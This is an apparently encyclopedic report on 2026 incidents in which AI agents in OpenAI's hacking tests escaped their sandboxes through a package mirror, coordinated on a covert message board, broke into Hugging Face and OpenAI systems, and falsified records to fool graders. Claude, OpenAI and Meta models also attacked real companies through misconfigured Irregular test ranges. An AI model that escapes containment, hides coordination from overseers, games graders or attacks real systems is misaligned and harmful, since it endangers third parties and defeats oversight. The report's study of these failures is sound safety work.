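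From 13 May, other agents exploring the mirror found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because the shared credential OpenAI had given its agents for getting packages also let them write files and read what others had written. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes all connected to one server.

Separate credentials might not have been enough to keep the agents apart. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity. Agents could therefore notice one another's package downloads even before any of them had left a message.

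On 26 May, agents got online through the mirror, relying partly on information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated experiment misused another shared service, the web cache, by publishing through it under other people's accounts instead of only reading. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository on the site. They also set up a small program there that relayed web traffic, and sent a Google search through the program for a file they had been trying to download. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

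By 17 June, agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of the mirror. On 26 June, they shared instructions for getting online through it. Later that day, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack, found a flaw in the way the mirror renewed access tokens. They used the flaw to become administrators. Within three days they were running their own code on the mirror. They used the board to share commands, results and credentials, so later agents could start from what earlier ones had worked out.

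Wijk and colleagues provide some outside confirmation of this. They read the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access. That agent had come across a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another. Wijk and colleagues saw no other transcripts from before 6 July, so the rest of the board's early history depends on OpenAI's account.

### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

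OpenAI's staff came across the board at least twice before it caused an outage. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it and also saw agents getting internet access they weren't allowed to have. OpenAI doesn't report what the team did about this.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. Attackers often do this before choosing a target. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

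OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps the activity looked normal, since agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to probe systems. But the mirror was not one of their targets, and agents had become its administrators the day before. OpenAI's report first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July.

The agents carried on for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the mirror made it unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring systems raised another alert. This time, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

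OpenAI had a rebuilt mirror running by 6 July. It stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repairs dealt with the incident as a server compromise. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response still didn't know about it or understand its significance. The repairs removed the old messages and the shared credential, but not whatever had led agents to look for one another. Agents built a new board on the rebuilt mirror on 8 July and used it to coordinate the intrusion into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both the May sighting and the June alert as missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could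 have led to an earlier response.

### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning, actions and answers from millions of past runs to find out why the agents behaved this way. It found that models had learned during training to probe their surroundings and exploit weaknesses, especially when a tool or internet connection was missing or broken.

In one example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a social media site inside the test environment. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched the machine, found that its browser was running with full administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received a reward that reinforced this behaviour, as did the agent that copied the software library.

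Broken tasks are a particular problem in reinforcement learning. If the intended route doesn't work, an agent can earn the reward only by breaking the rules, so training can reinforce only successes that involve breaking them. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to catch them all. One possible remedy is to let agents report a task as broken and reward them when they are right.

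OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that later caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Cheating also increased across the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it was milder, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history.

The habit of leaving notes may have a separate origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes some models generalised from this and began to collaborate even when the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent first wrote something to a shared service as a memory aid or to test the service. Another agent found the text, inferred that others were present and started using the service to communicate. Over the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate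 of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

The research model probably learned partly from the board. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about a month after the first note. OpenAI confirms that it trained its research model while the board and the route to the internet were available. An agent that got help from the board could therefore have earned a reward using that help, but OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened.

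### Unsolved tasks and persistent agents

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a specified vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability in an attack. Some of the vulnerabilities can't be used this way, and the benchmark's developers can't always tell which ones. Wijk and colleagues cite the developers' estimate that about 30–40% of the targets are impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had solved.

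These figures seem inconsistent, because 30–40% of 898 is about 270 to 360 tasks. The scoring may explain this. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent had used the specified vulnerability. A task that was impossible as designed could then still count as solved if an agent got the right answer another way.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Comparing 93% with 22% shows that unsolved tasks were heavily over-represented, but it understates the difference between an unsolved task and a solved one. For that, each group's share of the discussed tasks has to be divided by the number of tasks in the group:

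| Tasks in ExploitGym | Number | Share of discussed tasks | Share divided by number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never solved | 198 | 93% | 0.47% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 7% | 0.01% |

Dividing 0.47 by 0.01 gives 47, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. If the 93% was rounded from a share between 92.5% and 93.5%, the ratio was between about 44 and 51. OpenAI doesn't say which weeks the 93% covers, so that figure may largely describe the board that agents built after 7 July.

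The ratio doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the agents to use the board. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck has more time to explore and come across the messages. OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent reason, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. Some agents in these tests could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. It had also trained the research model to be persistent. Since hard tasks and long reasoning tend to go together, OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributed. A fairer comparison would give agents the same amount of reasoning on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

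All these figures come from OpenAI's own analyses. The company calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It is hard to accept that this combination was rare, because agents had already been leaving notes for two months, in ordinary training tasks as well as hacking tests. Several researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had generally tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

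The outside investigators support OpenAI's account of the impossible tasks. In the July transcripts, the agents that looked for ways to cheat through the mirror usually had tasks that could not be solved as intended. But the investigation did not cover the causes in training, so the claim that rewards taught the models to probe their surroundings still rests on OpenAI's review of its own records.

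## The break-out from OpenAI's cyber tests into Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, a day after it rebuilt the package mirror. By 13 July, agents in those tests had run their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, copied private source code and data, and taken over the mirror again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

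### From the restart to Hugging Face's servers

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, and many of them ran for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used OpenAI's persistent research model, which the company never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Both models ran without misuse classifiers.

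The sandboxes had no direct internet access. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent got through. The agents mainly got out by using a previously unknown flaw in the mirror. They also started their new message board on 8 July.

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines running their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the mirror instead. The same day, agents broke into an application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put the application online without requiring a login. The application gave the agents freer internet access than the mirror did, and they used it as a base.

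The agents suspected that Hugging Face hosted material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset on the site and posted them to the message board. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited unsafe handling of uploaded files. A Hugging Face server processed the dataset and returned confidential settings, including credentials. That afternoon, another agent used a related weakness to run commands on a server.

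Credentials on the compromised servers gave access to much more of the company's infrastructure. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

The attack slowed at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

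### What the agents took

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for databases, cloud services, the company's private network and its internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys for outside services.

Some of the stolen data was private test material. One agent copied a 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public Hugging Face dataset. Agents also took a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account and copied it into OpenAI's research environment. A GPT-5.6 agent put a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Leaks of this kind can spoil later tests, although encryption would have kept most people from reading the 16 MB archive.

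Agents tried once to change Hugging Face's source code. They submitted a draft change to a private repository, which set off an automated job there, but the change never became part of the company's software. This is consistent with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, which reported that the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had checked that its published software was clean.

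That first notice mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Hugging Face was then still investigating whether the attack had affected customers' data, and OpenAI's August list is much longer. Early descriptions of the damage as limited therefore need some caution.

### Other people's accounts

In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that during the incident agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. Agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also found that agents had entered a few such accounts in other evaluations.

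Agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in one user's storage account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's August report doesn't name the service that hosted the account. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account, and Modal has confirmed that its own platform stayed secure.

These assurances cover the companies that run the services, but not their customers. Modal's customer lost control of its container, and the owner of the storage account unknowingly hosted material from an attack on another company. An investigator who found their accounts in Hugging Face's logs could have suspected both of them.

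### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

The agents also attacked the research systems that ran their tests. On 9 July, one agent got the mirror to store the agent's own file under the name of a trusted CyberGym image, a template for starting containers. If OpenAI's systems had used the false image to start the agent's target machine, the agent would have controlled that machine. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems used it.

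On 13 July, agents ran code on the mirror and stole the key that it used to sign administrators' access tokens. They left a copy of the key material in a part of the mirror that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, agents running on a different research model found the material and made themselves administrators. They then gained full control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud.

Also on 19 July, other agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a machine that ran the mirror. That day, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created network connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

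### How the companies made the connection

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself through a combination of signals in its security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The attackers had been running without misuse classifiers, which are similar to the filters that blocked Hugging Face's requests.

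OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the mirror. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after one of the agents captured its flag.

At that point nobody at OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the agents' storage account and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's mirror and the same storage account. Willison (2026) picks out this exchange as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

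OpenAI says that the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. But one of those attacks set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect the agents to the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, or might have heard about it from Hugging Face.

### The METR and Redwood review

Wijk and colleagues, the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of 19 July. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies.

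OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review. The reviewers say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The evidence improved greatly between visits. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack taken from a random sample, they could trace only three to an agent in that set. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set, found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

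About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some of this is a selection effect, since most agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Agents also passed work to one another there, though, and many helped with projects that had no clear benefit for their own task.

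The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The reviewers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

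The transcripts were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify them. This was an awkward choice because the same model had powered some of the attackers. It made mistakes that the reviewers noticed only later, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that it had lied, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. The number of participants is therefore an estimate. It is much more certain that the board existed and that the agents cooperated, because the reviewers also read many of the messages themselves.

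The reviewers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the grader. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the reviewers received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

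### Answers or a way to fool the grader

In its July statement, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Its August report also says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but adds that they tried to trick the evaluator.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the grader would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified vulnerability. Many of them had tasks for which this was impossible.

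As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, without accessing Hugging Face.

The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their goals. It classified 97 as seeking the grader's code, information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts; an agent could be in both groups. When the model had to choose one main goal for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

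METR and Redwood stated the finding more firmly to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calling the grader the main reason for the attack. The reviewers didn't check the classifications closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate because another agent's transcript could contain both a solution and clues about grading. Still, their explanation is better supported than OpenAI's first one because it accounts for why agents that already had the flags kept going. If it is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

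### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs on a sandbox the agents had used, and compared them with records from its own platform. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

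*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, in a passage quoted by skybrian, puts the length of the intrusion into Hugging Face's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. This is consistent with OpenAI's records, which show the first disclosure of data from a production server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 58 hours before the last action Hugging Face recovered. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's investigation, but they draw on different logs.

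The companies disagree more about who carried out the attack. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent" that worked through many short-lived sandboxes, while the outside reviewers found hundreds of separate agents. Hugging Face saw the commands that reached its systems and the agents' base, but not the message board, which was inside OpenAI. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials could easily have looked like one attacker.

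### The claim of a hundredfold reduction

OpenAI argues that the incident does not reflect how its products behave. It cites its preliminary finding that the software and standing instructions used in production can make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI built the test behind this finding only after the incident.

The evidence for this is thin. In one part of its August report, OpenAI says it used the ChatGPT set-up, but elsewhere it names Codex, its coding product. It does not give the rates before and after, the number of runs or the name of the model. It also does not say whether the test agents could find messages from other agents, although such messages had drawn many agents into the July attack.

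The test may not have used the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI stopped running that research model by 25 July and told the outside reviewers that its researchers no longer had access to it. Unless the experiments took place in the few days before then, they must have used a different model. A result for GPT-5.6 Sol would be useful for judging a product, but would be weaker evidence about a model trained to be unusually persistent.

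OpenAI's production safeguards could plausibly make such dangerous actions much less common. The production instructions for Codex tell the model to stay within bounds, whereas OpenAI's research tests use shorter, more generic instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the production safeguards, but think it likely that the misuse classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

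Even if the figure is right, its value depends on how many agents a company runs. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would attack an outside system, and that a company runs 20,000 agents. It should expect 20 attackers. A hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number to 0.2, but the chance of at least one attacker is still

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that agents act independently, which they did not do in July. One agent found the Hugging Face tokens and shared them, and hundreds of agents then joined the attack. When agents share a message board, a single attacker can do far more harm than the calculation implies.

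### A rare combination or poor containment

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These factors help explain why agents tried to get out, but not why they succeeded.

Outside experts focused on that second question. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard University said OpenAI had not sandboxed or monitored the test particularly well. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, thought OpenAI should have found a way to disconnect the test environment from the outside world. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far.

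These experts spoke before OpenAI had published its full report, and Saxe acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the set-up. OpenAI has some defence in the report's account that it had blocked direct internet access and that the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get around the block. Saxe also noted that companies had run tests like this for years, and that the change was in what the models could do. Controls that held weaker models may have become inadequate.

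But OpenAI had more warning than this defence implies. After the break-ins of May and June, it fixed the flaws it knew about and returned the mirror to the same role. Far more agents were then connected to the mirror than the outside reviewers later found on the board. OpenAI could have seen that the mirror was a likely way out, even without predicting the next flaw.

The report also supports Casper's criticism of the monitoring. OpenAI had mainly used chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's reasoning and actions, on its staff's coding agents rather than on research tests. OpenAI now believes its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, staff could have stopped the attack even with the impossible tasks, the persistent models and the message board.

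Containment would also have limited the damage from training failures that OpenAI had not yet found. Agents with impossible tasks might still have cheated or wasted computing time, but without a route through the mirror they would have found it much harder to reach another company. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to the mirror, and it later removed the mirror from that environment.

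## A test range left connected to the internet: the Irregular incidents

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own old hacking tests for similar break-outs. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither of the two organisations it first managed to contact had noticed the break-in.

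All three incidents took place in test environments run by Irregular, an independent company that carries out cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed their own incidents involving Irregular, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

### The false instruction

Anthropic wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, so they had reason to treat anything they could reach as part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

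The models reached the internet in different ways. One container had direct access, and in another test the model went through the machines it was supposed to attack. The runs were also long, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a model that got stuck had plenty of time to look elsewhere.

### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August 2026, explains how one simulated target led to a real one. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such a name doesn't belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website with a matching domain.

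The instructions gave the model both the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. A model that used only the addresses stayed inside the test, but one that searched for the name could find the real website and attack it over the open connection. The matching name would have been harmless if the network had been closed.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs of this test. A longer analysis that Anthropic published on 9 September follows one of these runs closely. In that run, the model had to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. It attacked the simulated target without success for about 1,800 actions, then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real site.

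Across the four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it disclosed in July. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model also read users' chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July report had not mentioned the deletion.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the target was real never led it to stop the attack.

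### The malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company. It found a document with instructions for the company's new developers to install a Python package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Nobody had registered a package under that name, so the model decided to publish a malicious one and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but the model published the package on the real PyPI.

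The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to find money to pay for a number, including cryptocurrency, but failed. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Anthropic argues that a human contestant who had to go this far would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

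PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. That probably limited the damage, but one company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package. The model used them to get into the company's live database, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

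Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and it took the date of 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged. When the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the simulation. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

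### The scan of 9,000 targets

An internal research model, which Anthropic rates as about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the task because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and ended up on the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. It found evidence on both sides, such as a certificate that matched the genuine one and some replies that arrived faster than it expected from a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

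It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It assumed that machines with addresses close to its lost target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application with basic, well-known techniques. It downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it saw the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

### The January incident that the first search missed

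Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It occurred in a January 2026 run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target another machine's network address, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible.

The model tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's control software. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it found a way onto the internet and onto a machine belonging to an outside party. A file there contained a password, which the model used to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. In its reasoning, the model mostly treated the machine as part of the exercise and questioned this at only one point.

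Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three, because the model repeatedly tried to stop. The case shows that a working way to give up can be a safety feature. In a later experiment, Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it found that its target was gone, and told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task every time, within four turns.

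### Six runs in 141,006

For its July report, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them involved a break-in:

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501, or about one run in 23,500.

This figure is the share of searched runs in which Anthropic found a break-in, not the chance that a Claude model will attack a real system when it has the opportunity. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the runs had a live connection, an unsolved task and a real system that the model could mistake for its target. If only 60 runs had met all three conditions, six break-ins would mean a rate of 10%. The six runs also weren't all independent, since four were attempts at the same test and affected the same company.

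The count was incomplete as well. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that included the January run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. This review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious.

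Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure only because Anthropic added a large number of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible.

Anthropic also ran a test designed to provoke the behaviour, using simulated hacking tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. This figure overstates the general rate because an automated tester was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour. The model also correctly believed that the environments were simulated. The chance of an attack depends heavily on the situation, and none of these figures can be applied to ordinary use.

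The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale. A company that has reported no such incidents may not have looked as hard.

### The same website, attacked by several companies' models

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too. OpenAI's account closely matches the Opus 4.7 case. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, the environment was connected by mistake, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. One model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, though its audit was still under way.

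Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quote its statement that a model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after a misconfiguration by Irregular. They also cite a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the internal environment of the company it breached. A spokesperson for Irregular said this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

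Irregular's post supports this, as it describes models from a few of its customers attacking the same domain. Opus 4.7 may have found traces of the other models. On the real company's system, it found user accounts with names such as "ctf" (short for "capture the flag"), which Anthropic suspects other AI models had created. The accounts could equally have come from Anthropic's own runs.

Irregular goes further and attributes the whole affair to "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Each of Anthropic's July incidents involved a different scenario, and the January run used yet another challenge. The malicious package, the scan of 9,000 targets and the January break-in did not involve a matching company name. All four Anthropic incidents did share the open connection and the false instruction. Fixing the name would therefore have protected one company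 but left the other routes to harm open.

Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also pointed out that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is designed. Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run would directly address only the last. Testers could avoid the problem by registering the fictional company's domain themselves.

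Irregular has not published the total number of incidents, but reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It also explains that monitoring is difficult because ordinary security tools raise alarms about the attacks that a hacking test is supposed to produce. Customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a testing company should have solved this before selling its services. In a test that is meant to be offline, a simpler check is to treat any successful connection to the public internet as a fault, whether or not the traffic looks like an attack.

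Irregular defends controlled internet access in some tests, arguing that real attackers use the internet. That is a reasonable argument for tests designed with such access, but it doesn't explain why these models were told they had none. Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI plans to contribute. The August post gave no publication date.

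### Operational failure or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend). It thought the false instruction had given the models arguably reasonable grounds for treating real systems as simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

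Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It identifies two problems in their behaviour. One is biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, which means pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received during the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the run. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but didn't do so while pursuing its plan.

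Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the transcript after changing what it had just seen. In reruns that began just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because if a mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour.

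The research model's decision to stop now looks less reassuring. Anthropic reran the transcript from the moment the model recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic concedes that the original outcome may have been lucky. The model might have stopped later in many of the other attempts, but it could have done more damage first.

Opus 4.7 fits the operational explanation better, though not completely. It knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut that to about 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A prompt with clear limits would probably have prevented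 this incident. But the model almost never asked whether it had permission, and when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns began partway through a transcript, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already there, and Anthropic used other AI models to classify many of the answers. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 doubted its own claims. Still, the revised conclusion is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic than the one it replaced.

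METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. The initial agreement, from September, was for eight weeks. METR's other work on Anthropic does not resolve the questions about these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that report, which Anthropic wrote in August. On 5 November, METR also published a study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

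The Next Web describes Anthropic's findings as a problem with the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. That explains how the models got online, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a network fault doesn't explain why one model tried to give up while another went looking for cryptocurrency.

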